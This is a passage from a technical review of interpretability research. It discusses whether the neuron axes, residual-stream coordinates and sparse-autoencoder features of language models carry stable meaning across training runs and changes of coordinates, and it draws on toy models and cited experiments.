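A fixed angle may have no semantic meaning. A right angle between the arrows for gender and language need not mean that the model's log-odds for the two vary independently. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the dot product of the context vector with the gender arrow, and those of "roi" against "king" are its dot product with the language arrow. If the context vectors were spread evenly over the sphere, the log-odds for perpendicular arrows would be uncorrelated.

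But texts needn't produce an even spread. Suppose the toy model's contexts are (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), all equally common and on the same circle. The first coordinate is the log-odds for gender and the second is the log-odds for language. Their correlation is 0.8, even though the arrows are perpendicular.

### Which solutions does training favour?

Equivalent models score the same on the training objective, but the training procedure favours some over others. Most procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. In the toy model, the squares of the token coordinates sum to 4 before the shear and 8 after it, so weight decay would favour the original model if nothing else differed. In a real network, the shear also changes the matrices that produce the context vectors, and their weights count too. A rotation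 leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so weight decay doesn't favour one rotated solution over another.

This preference can be weak. In an attention head, one can multiply the query matrix by c and divide the key matrix by c. The sum of their squared norms is smallest when the norms are equal, so weight decay should balance them. Kim found that in practice it doesn't. In Pythia 410M, a small open language model, the query and key norms drifted apart during training, by a factor of up to about 6 in the deeper layers.

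The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also updates equivalent models differently. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Kim gives the example of a model that outputs the product of its two weights, a and b. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both output 1. If the loss is half the squared output, Adam's first step reduces each weight by the learning rate, say 0.01. The outputs are then 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.980 and 9.99 × 0.09 ≈ 0.899, so the models are no longer equivalent after one step.

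Kim proves that gradient descent, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and the other standard optimisers all have this problem if both models use the same learning rate. The effect can be large. Kim trained a model with 124 million parameters, rescaled its paired matrices in a way that changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001, and resumed training. The model finished with a perplexity of 24.6, compared with 20.8 for an unedited copy. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

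Adam also breaks rotational symmetry, because its steps depend on the choice of axes. In plain gradient descent, rotating the coordinates simply rotates the steps. If the gradient is (3, 1), gradient descent moves along the line through (3, 1), but Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates, so it moves along the line through (1, 1). If the axes were rotated so that one lay along the gradient, Adam would move along the gradient too. Gong and colleagues use this dependence in an optimiser that chooses rotated axes during training. It trained language models about 1.3 times as efficiently as AdamW, which would be impossible if the choice of axes made no difference.

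Training can therefore leave traces in the stored coordinates even where the architecture has no preferred axes. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, cites evidence that this happens in the residual stream, which has no preferred axes before training.

A biased training procedure can still produce different results from different random starting points, so the claim that every angle in a trained network is a stable outcome of training needs evidence from repeated runs. Nelson and colleagues compared two runs of Pythia-160M and found encouraging evidence that a rotation with rescaling related the runs' vectors almost as well as a general linear map did.

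*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) compared two models with 125 million parameters that differed only in their random seeds. Oskin aligned the models by the directions from which they read out tokens, but their middle-layer directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. The symmetry of the residual stream cannot explain this mismatch, because it rotates every layer in the same way. At least in this pair, the relation between a concept's middle-layer direction and the output directions depended on the training run. The concepts could still have had similar angles to one another in both runs.

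### Should a comparison ignore every linear map?

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues rejected similarity scores that are unchanged by all invertible linear maps, partly because such maps can affect training. As evidence, they pointed to the popularity of batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's activity during training. These scores would not register that rescaling, even though it considerably affects how networks learn.

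This is a good reason to keep track of scale and angle when asking what a training procedure produces. It doesn't apply to claims about predictions, which stay the same however hard the network was to train. For present-day language models, the argument also rules out the scores Kornblith and colleagues recommended, which ignore rotations, because Adam is sensitive to rotations too. If a score may ignore only changes that don't affect training, it would have to count a rotated copy of a network as a different representation.

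Their other argument was that such scores become uninformative when the width is at least the number of samples. This was a practical problem in 2019, because some layers of convolutional image networks had more neurons than the training set had images, but more data removes it. A linear map between two representations of width d has d² adjustable numbers, and n samples impose nd conditions on it. When n is much larger than d, most pairs of representations have no exact linear map between them, so finding one is informative.

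## Do individual neurons carry meaning of their own?

Many interpretability results are about a single coordinate. A researcher collects the texts for which that coordinate is largest, notices what they have in common, and labels the coordinate accordingly. In the last layer, the model's predictions can't justify such a label.

In the toy model, the second coordinate of a context vector (a, b) is b, the log-odds of "roi" against "king", so a researcher would label it "French". The shear turns (a, b) into (a, b − a), so in the sheared model the second coordinate measures French minus female. For the context (2, 1), the second coordinate is 1 in the original model and −1 in the sheared one, although both models give "roi" 2.7 times the probability of "king". In any basis, some linear function of the context vector gives the log-odds for French, but whether a single coordinate does so depends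 on the basis.

Researchers call a basis privileged if the architecture or training distinguishes it from its rotations. Papers use "neuron" for both the hidden units of an MLP layer and the coordinates of the residual stream, but the case for a privileged basis is very different for the two.

### Neurons in MLP layers

In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function singles out the neurons' axes. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, whereas in a purely linear layer it would cancel. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made this point in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

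A privileged axis doesn't necessarily represent a single concept. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't each have their own axis. A label such as "legal texts" can correctly describe part of what a neuron responds to and still leave out most of it.

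The first tests of whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions in activation space used image networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activate a single neuron with the images that score highest along a random direction. The two sets looked equally coherent, so they concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than individual neurons. In 2017, Bau and colleagues instead counted how many labelled concepts, such as objects and textures, at least one neuron detected. Randomly rotating the activation space lowered the count, although the rotation preserved the information.

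Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, separated two questions that these tests combine. They first asked whether the axes matter within one network. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the inputs to a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights.

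They then compared separately trained networks and found that the axes that mattered within each network didn't recur from one to the next. For each pair of networks, they reordered the neurons to make the two sets of activations as similar as possible. The similarity hardly changed as they made the networks wider, and in all but the narrowest networks, untrained pairs matched better than trained pairs.

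### When should two networks share their neurons?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that networks should share their neurons under certain conditions. The name refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

Suppose the neurons in one network receive the inputs z₁ and z₂, while those in another receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, so the two sets of inputs are linearly related. After ReLU, the first network's outputs bend where z₁ or z₂ crosses zero, and the second network's outputs bend where z₁ = −z₂ or z₁ = z₂. Because a linear map can't move these bends, the two networks' inputs to the next layer can't also be linearly related if that layer uses these neurons.

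If two networks are linearly related both before and after a nonlinearity, the neurons used for the task must match one to one, apart from their order and scale. A neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero on the data and its output affects the next layer. The guaranteed share of matching neurons is m/d, where d is the layer's width and m is the smallest number of used neurons with which such a network can solve the task. For example, if 300 used neurons would be enough in a layer of 1,000, only 30% of the layer's neurons are guaranteed to match.

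A further theorem requires linear agreement only at the last layer. If the networks contain no redundant neurons, the earlier layers then agree linearly too, except for special settings of the weights that have probability zero. Linear identifiability guarantees agreement at the last layer when two models make identical predictions and satisfy the diversity condition. For models that only nearly agree, Yamins and Nayebi have a version with error bounds, but it assumes a small mismatch between the last layer's vectors, which a small KL divergence between the predictions doesn't guarantee.

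Brown and colleagues widened a standard network by up to 32 times for a fairly easy classification task. Such networks probably have many redundant neurons, so the results don't contradict the theorems, but they do make it doubtful that the theorems' conditions hold in practice. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large language models come closer to meeting those conditions, because next-token prediction is so hard and bigger models keep improving at it. They leave it to future work to measure how many neurons the task requires.

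In a transformer, the theory predicts shared axes inside the MLP layers and matching structure in the attention heads, up to the symmetries of each head. It predicts no shared axes in the residual stream, where the representations of two networks need to match only up to a linear map.

### Large coordinates in the residual stream

In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. One would instead expect each feature to be spread over all the coordinates, because no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time.

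Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates had such outliers. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for numbers drawn from a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of each vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. In the trained model the kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the vectors.

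They then ruled out other causes. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors gave the stored axes no real advantage. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, so the layers computed in one basis and passed information along in another. This model learned as well as an ordinary one. Its outliers appeared in the layers' basis, where the weights are stored, while the stream had a kurtosis of 3. That left the Adam optimiser, whose steps depend on the choice of axes, as the most likely cause.

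Later experiments support the suspicion. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps don't depend on the choice of axes. Both runs reached the same loss, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD.

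Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a similar contrast in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for SGD. Their SGD model was also the worst at prediction, so the difference in kurtosis could reflect how well the models had learned. They ran a more direct test with their own optimiser, OrthoAdam, which does Adam's calculations in a randomly rotated basis. It removed the outliers without making the model worse. Because OrthoAdam differs from Adam only in the axes it uses, this is good evidence that Adam's dependence on the stored axes produces the outliers.

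None of this gives the large coordinates a meaning. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and suggest that they are a by-product of the optimiser and correspond to no feature of the text. *S2D* (2026), which describes a training method that makes models easier to compress, also attributes their size to the optimiser. The stored axes may still help the optimiser. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the whole parameter space, although some structured rotations do no harm.

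Adam also can't favour one particular coordinate over the others. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that if the coordinates are reordered or their signs flipped, Adam's steps change in the same way. This is because Adam scales its steps using the squares of the gradient's coordinates. Reordering the coordinates reorders the squares, and flipping a sign leaves its square unchanged. Singh's experiments don't cover the residual stream, but the same arithmetic applies there. Two training runs that both favour the stored axes could therefore put the same feature on coordinate 17 in one model and on coordinate 402, with the opposite sign, in the other. A test for shared axes has to allow for both reordering and sign flips.

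### Do residual axes line up across models?

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers, and three used the Mamba architecture instead.

To compare two models, they gave both the same 627 sentences and recorded how each coordinate varied across them. They matched each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of the other with the strongest correlation, ignoring sign. They then measured each matched pair's correlation on held-out sentences and averaged over all pairs. Finally, they gradually rotated one model's vectors towards a random orientation and repeated the matching. A rotation preserves every distance between the vectors, so any change in the average correlation must come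 from how the vectors line up with the axes.

With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 comparisons. The comparison with a second Pythia-160M, trained from a different random seed, had a higher native correlation of 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other comparisons.

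Axes that recur across models don't have to correspond to anything a person would recognise, so de Varda and colleagues also compared them with activity in the brain's language areas as people read the same sentences. They did the same with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is.

| Target | Native score minus rotated score | Comparisons with a positive difference |
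|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

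The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of a coordinate's variance, and 0.25 to about 6%. For the brain data, the native axes score only 0.065 and 0.071, partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable parts of the language areas, two recordings of the same person reading the same sentences correlated on average at only 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other.

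De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the highest score. This rotation beat the native axes for every model and target, by a wide margin except on the brain data. A single rotation for all the linguistic properties reached average correlations of 0.78 for grammaticality, 0.68 for word endings and about 0.59 for the other three. They therefore call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random axes but far from the best.

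However, the best rotation is a generous standard because a rotation can place any chosen direction on an axis. For a single property, the highest score is therefore that of the best linear readout. The high scores show that directions for the linguistic properties exist and mostly lie off the native axes. But these properties account for only 23 directions in spaces of at least 768 dimensions, so the scores don't show that some rotation would give every axis a meaning.

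De Varda and colleagues fitted a linear readout for each linguistic property and found that, in every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the native basis than after random rotations. They also compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, at five sizes and 29 stages of training. The advantage of the native basis averaged 0.003 before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end, with most of the growth coming late. Most of the effect therefore comes from training, and little of it from the architecture.

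Yamins and Nayebi's theory doesn't predict this preference in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may cause it indirectly, though they have not tested this. Adam separately scales the update to each weight that carries an MLP neuron's output into the stream. If a residual coordinate then receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, and those neurons recur across models, the coordinate would respond to the same things they do.

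These averages show that residual coordinates tend to be slightly more informative than random directions, but they are only weak evidence for a researcher's label on any particular coordinate. To claim that coordinate 17 is special, the researcher would have to show that it tracks the labelled concept better than most random directions in the same layer do.

### Are two training runs rotated copies of each other?

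*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), from earlier in the same year, seems to support the opposite view. McCann compared nine Pythia-70M models that differ only in their random seeds and concluded that their residual streams differ by a random rotation.

The main experiment used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder determines how active each dictionary feature is, and a decoder stores the direction that each feature adds. McCann trained an autoencoder on one model and applied it to the others. He scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. From the third layer onwards the average scores were negative, meaning the reconstructions were worse than guessing the average vector.

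McCann then used a single batch of text to fit one rotation for each pair of models at each point in the network. After the second model's vectors were rotated to match the first model's orientation, the same dictionary scored between 0.85 and 0.99. Steering vectors had a similar problem without the rotation. Three vectors from one model changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed its own. The coordinates of a dictionary feature or a steering vector therefore mean little outside the training run they came from.

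The recovery is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. In a smaller model that McCann also studied, the dictionary reconstructed random noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. A rotation that lines up the directions of greatest variance might therefore restore the score even if the features differed.

A stricter test is whether the same features are active on the same words. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The rotation clearly removes some of the disagreement, but much of it remains.

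The models are also not rotated copies of each other in the sense of the residual stream's symmetry, which requires the same rotation at every layer. McCann instead fitted a separate rotation at each point. In the smaller model, he also searched for a single rotation that, combined with the other symmetries, would make two networks' weights match. The worst mismatch was still about 280 times the threshold he had set in advance.

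### A puzzle about matching dictionaries

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained a separate dictionary on each model and matched the features by the cosine between their decoder directions. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. His explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

A decoder has to rebuild the vectors of its own model, so if those vectors are rotated, the directions that stand for the same features should be rotated too. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves a direction almost perpendicular to where it started. Even the closest match among 4,096 unrelated directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16, so shared features in randomly rotated frames can't produce cosines above 0.9.

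The cosines may reflect a shared starting point, if all the dictionaries started from the same random values and training moved their decoder directions only a little. This is a guess, because McCann doesn't describe the starting values, but training the dictionaries from different starting values would test it. The failed transfers hold either way, because they measure reconstruction directly. Whether a dictionary's features are unique is a separate question.

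### Could McCann's tests miss a small preference?

If the rotation between two models were completely random, their native axes would match no better than rotated ones, and de Varda and colleagues should have found no difference. Their training experiment included Pythia-70M, the same kind of model McCann studied, so the two studies can't both be exactly right. But McCann's tests are not well suited to detecting shared axes.

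McCann first measured the distance between each fitted rotation R and the identity matrix I, which leaves every coordinate in place. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of R − I. For a d-dimensional rotation, it equals √(2d − 2t), where t is the sum of R's diagonal entries. A random rotation has t close to zero, so at a width of 512 its distance from I is about √1024 = 32.00. The fitted rotations had an average distance of 31.99.

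However, the test can't distinguish a random rotation from shared axes in a shuffled order, which is the kind of sharing that Adam's symmetry would allow. If the two models had exactly the same axes in a random order, one coordinate would stay in place on average, so t would be about 1 and the distance about 31.97, which is within the range McCann observed.

McCann's comparison of eigenvalues has the same weakness, because a random reordering of the coordinates would pass the test too. The eigenvalues of a random rotation are spread almost evenly around a circle in the complex plane. A reordering that moves k coordinates round in a cycle also has k evenly spaced eigenvalues, and a random reordering of 512 coordinates consists mostly of a few long cycles.

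Only one of McCann's measurements concerns shared axes. The average distance from each fitted rotation to its closest reordering was 29.6. This rules out fully shared axes, for which the distance would be near zero. McCann attributes the drop from 32.0 to picking the best reordering, which would bring any random rotation closer, but he doesn't simulate how large that effect should be.

A rough calculation suggests that the observed distance of 29.6 is slightly too small for a random rotation. In a random rotation of this size, the largest entry in a row averages about 0.135. If a reordering could use the largest entry in every row, the distance would be √(1024 − 2 × 512 × 0.135), or about 29.8. A real reordering can use each column only once, so it does no better than this. If McCann's matching also allowed sign flips, the limit falls to about 29.6, and it becomes doubtful that the observed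 distance is too small.

An axis preference as small as the one de Varda and colleagues measured would be easy to miss here. Their average for Pythia at the end of training was 0.014, and raising each matched entry of the rotation by that much would reduce the distance by only about 0.24, or less than 1%. But McCann's distances vary by just 0.03 between comparisons, so a baseline of simulated random rotations, matched by the same procedure, should be enough to detect a shift of that size.

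## Can a sparse dictionary supply the missing basis?

If neither neurons nor residual coordinates are reliable units of meaning, researchers can try to learn better units from the activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of learned dictionary that McCann transferred between models.

An encoder first turns an activation h into a code z, a list of m numbers that are mostly zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

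ĥ = b + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₘuₘ.

Here b is a fixed offset, uᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ ≥ 0 is how active the feature is. There are usually far more features than coordinates. In its standard form, training minimises the average over many activations of

|h − ĥ|² + μ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared Euclidean length of the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight μ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser code. TopK autoencoders, a popular variant, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of each code.

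### Two assumptions in the loss

Without a sparsity penalty, one could multiply every code by any invertible matrix and the dictionary by its inverse, and get the same reconstructions. Yao and colleagues point out that a penalty on the separate entries limits this to matrices that reorder the entries or change their signs. For example, rotating the code (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives (2.1, 2.1), which raises the sum of the entries from 3 to 4.2.

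The reconstruction error fixes a metric on the activations. Suppose we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A. Multiplying the dictionary by A and the encoder's weights by A⁻¹ then preserves all the codes. But each error e becomes Ae, which has the same length as e for every e only if A is a rotation or reflection.

The penalty also depends on the metric. An autoencoder could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the codes and lengthening the feature vectors, so the standard method fixes every feature vector's length at 1. If a change of coordinates triples the length of one of these vectors, the vector must be scaled back to length 1 and its code tripled to compensate, which triples the feature's penalty.

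Psychologists faced a similar problem with factor analysis, which explains people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. Rotating the factors and adjusting how strongly each test depends on them to compensate leaves the fit unchanged, so the scores determine the factors only up to a rotation. In the 1930s and 1940s, Louis Thurstone proposed choosing a rotation with "simple structure", in which each test depends on only a few factors. This narrows the choice, but the quality of the fit can't show that minds are organised that way.

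### A stretch that changes the features

Suppose the toy model has three equally common contexts, (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), where the coordinates are the log-odds for female and for French. The first context favours female words, the second favours both female and French words, and the third favours French words.

Suppose we now train an autoencoder with no offset, two features, and one active feature per context. Two features can't point in three directions, so two of the contexts must share a feature. The table gives the smallest total squared error for each way of sharing.

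| Contexts that share a feature | Error in the original model | Error after the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| The two female contexts | 0.47 | 3.06 |
| The two French contexts | 0.76 | 1.88 |
| The first and third contexts | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The stretch multiplies the second coordinate of every context vector by 4 and divides the second coordinate of every token vector by 4, so no logit changes. In the original model, the best dictionary has a feature for the two female contexts, and a researcher would label it "female". In the stretched model, the best dictionary has a feature for the two French contexts instead.

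RMSNorm rules out such a stretch in the residual stream, and the rotations it allows leave the Euclidean loss unchanged. But the Euclidean metric may still be the wrong measure of how much an error affects the model. Even reading the vectors after the normalisation's gains instead of before them changes the metric.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested a related change on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. They whitened the activations, so that they varied equally in every direction and were uncorrelated, and trained the encoder and decoder in the new coordinates. For autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single feature rose from 76% to 81%, while the share of variance explained fell from 81% to 77%. They still measured reconstruction error in the original coordinates, so the experiment understates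 how much the choice of metric could matter.

They also suggest replacing the reconstruction error with the model's prediction loss, computed after the reconstruction passes through the remaining layers. This would remove the metric from the first term, because changes of coordinates that preserve the function don't affect predictions.

### When does sparsity determine the features?

Under strong conditions, sparsity forces every solution to have the same features. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem from dictionary learning that requires the spark condition, under which different codes with at most k active features always produce different activations. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both reconstruct a suitable set of activations exactly, using k features per activation, they are the same up to feature order and scale.

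These conditions don't depend on a metric. An invertible matrix keeps different activations different and a zero error at zero. With a third feature, the toy autoencoder could rebuild all three contexts exactly, and the stretch would transform the features in the same way as the activations.

However, the theorem's guarantee requires k·C(m, k)² activations, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800. For a typical dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active, it is more than 10³⁶⁰. The requirement may be pessimistic, since Song and colleagues recovered 16 true features with an average cosine of 0.97 by training TopK autoencoders on 50,000 synthetic activations. The spark condition is also hard to check, because computing the spark is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025).

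Real autoencoders also leave some error, and then lengths matter again. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two autoencoders with small errors have nearly the same features and codes if features occur together in varied enough combinations and both dictionaries D satisfy

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for codes z built from the features active in any two typical activations. This condition compares lengths, so a stretch of the activations can break it.

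The same paper shows that agreement between dictionaries doesn't guarantee agreement between codes. On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 after matching, but for a given activation, only 40% of the features active in either autoencoder were active in both. Allowing negative codes raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%. A more powerful encoder gave almost perfect agreement on synthetic data, but on Pythia it did slightly worse than the standard design (0.80 and 38%), despite having the lowest reconstruction error.

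### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, obtain a guarantee by training on differences between pairs of texts. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that a text's final-layer vector is a linear function of its concepts, Bc, where c lists the values of the concepts and B is an unknown matrix.
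2. Take pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, without labels saying which. The unchanged concepts cancel, so the difference between the two vectors is Bδ, where δ lists the changes. Only the columns of B for concepts that vary within some pair matter.
3. Assume that these columns are linearly independent and that the changes span the space of varying concepts. An autoencoder with one code entry per varying concept can then reach zero error. Whenever it does, its code is Lδ for some invertible matrix L.
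4. Require the code to have, on average, no more nonzero entries than δ. If the concepts change in varied enough combinations, any L that mixes them raises the average. L can therefore only reorder and rescale the concepts.

"Varied enough" means that, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one of the pairs that leave that concept fixed. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

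Suppose half the pairs change only gender and half change only language. A code with one entry for each concept has one nonzero entry per pair. If one entry were instead the sum of gender and language, and the other were language alone, the language pairs would have two nonzero entries and the average would rise to 1.5. But if gender and language always changed together, both codes would typically have two nonzero entries per pair, and sparsity couldn't distinguish them.

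The theorem needs no metric because it relies on zero error and a count of nonzero entries. In practice, Joshi and colleagues replace the count with a sum of absolute values, which depends on how the vectors are scaled. The theorem also requires the number of varying concepts to be known and no larger than the width of the model.

They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, scoring how well the code entries matched labelled concepts, with 1 for a perfect match. On a simple dataset with two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90, against 0.58 for the best ordinary sparse autoencoder. On more realistic data, its advantage was only 0.02 for truthfulness (0.76 against 0.74) and 0.01 for refusals (0.62 against 0.61).

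### Does a larger dictionary find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest.

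Other features in the larger dictionaries combined several features from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine features, although the six seem more basic.

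They looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features, used about four of them for each vector, and explained 55% of the variance in the vectors. For instance, it split the vector for "Einstein" into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features.

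### Does a new random seed find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting values differed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, one to one, first by encoder weights and then by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same match and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

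Two sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. When nine were trained, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Two larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared 30%. Many of the unshared features still had a clear interpretation, so a single run misses features that a researcher would find meaningful.

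Starting values can also make dictionaries look more alike, as may have happened with McCann's. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this helped another team match features between layers.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more optimistic picture. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared, using only the decoder vectors and the same threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder:

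| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the main setup, but only to about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

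Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces, though the individual features differ. Each run may therefore learn a different basis for the same subspace, as happened in a synthetic test where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. But in GPT-2 the unstable features occupy roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap between runs would arise by chance.

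Agreement between runs also depends heavily on how many features are active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three seeds on Pythia-70M. With 64 features active, 64% of the dictionary's features recurred in every run, compared with 56% with 128 active and only 3% with 256. The model's width is 512, so 256 is the largest number of active features for which the spark condition could hold. Most features in the dictionary with 256 active were rarely or never active, but only about 16% of the rest recurred.

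Lim and colleagues could use a single run to predict fairly well which features would recur. The best single predictor was the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours, and features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. This pattern could have arisen because a crowded feature has more chances of a coincidental near match. But at 64 and 128 active features, the activities of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, so most matches were real.

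Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the same features will recur across training runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one configuration on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens came close to the larger run's reconstruction quality, but only 2% of the features matched under Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

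### What can a claim about a feature say?

A feature that recurs across seeds is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But it may still depend on the coordinates, because every run uses the same loss and therefore the same metric. In the toy model, any run that reached the lowest loss would learn the "female" feature in the original coordinates and the "French" feature in the stretched ones. To test for this dependence, researchers would have to retrain the autoencoder after a change of coordinates that preserves the model's function, and see which features remain.

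A convincing feature label also doesn't show that a dictionary has found the missing basis. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, yet automatically generated descriptions of them could score highly.

The claim that a model "has a feature for female words" is therefore usually about both the model and a dictionary objective, which includes the metric, the number of features, the sparsity rule and the training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly recommends presenting the features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

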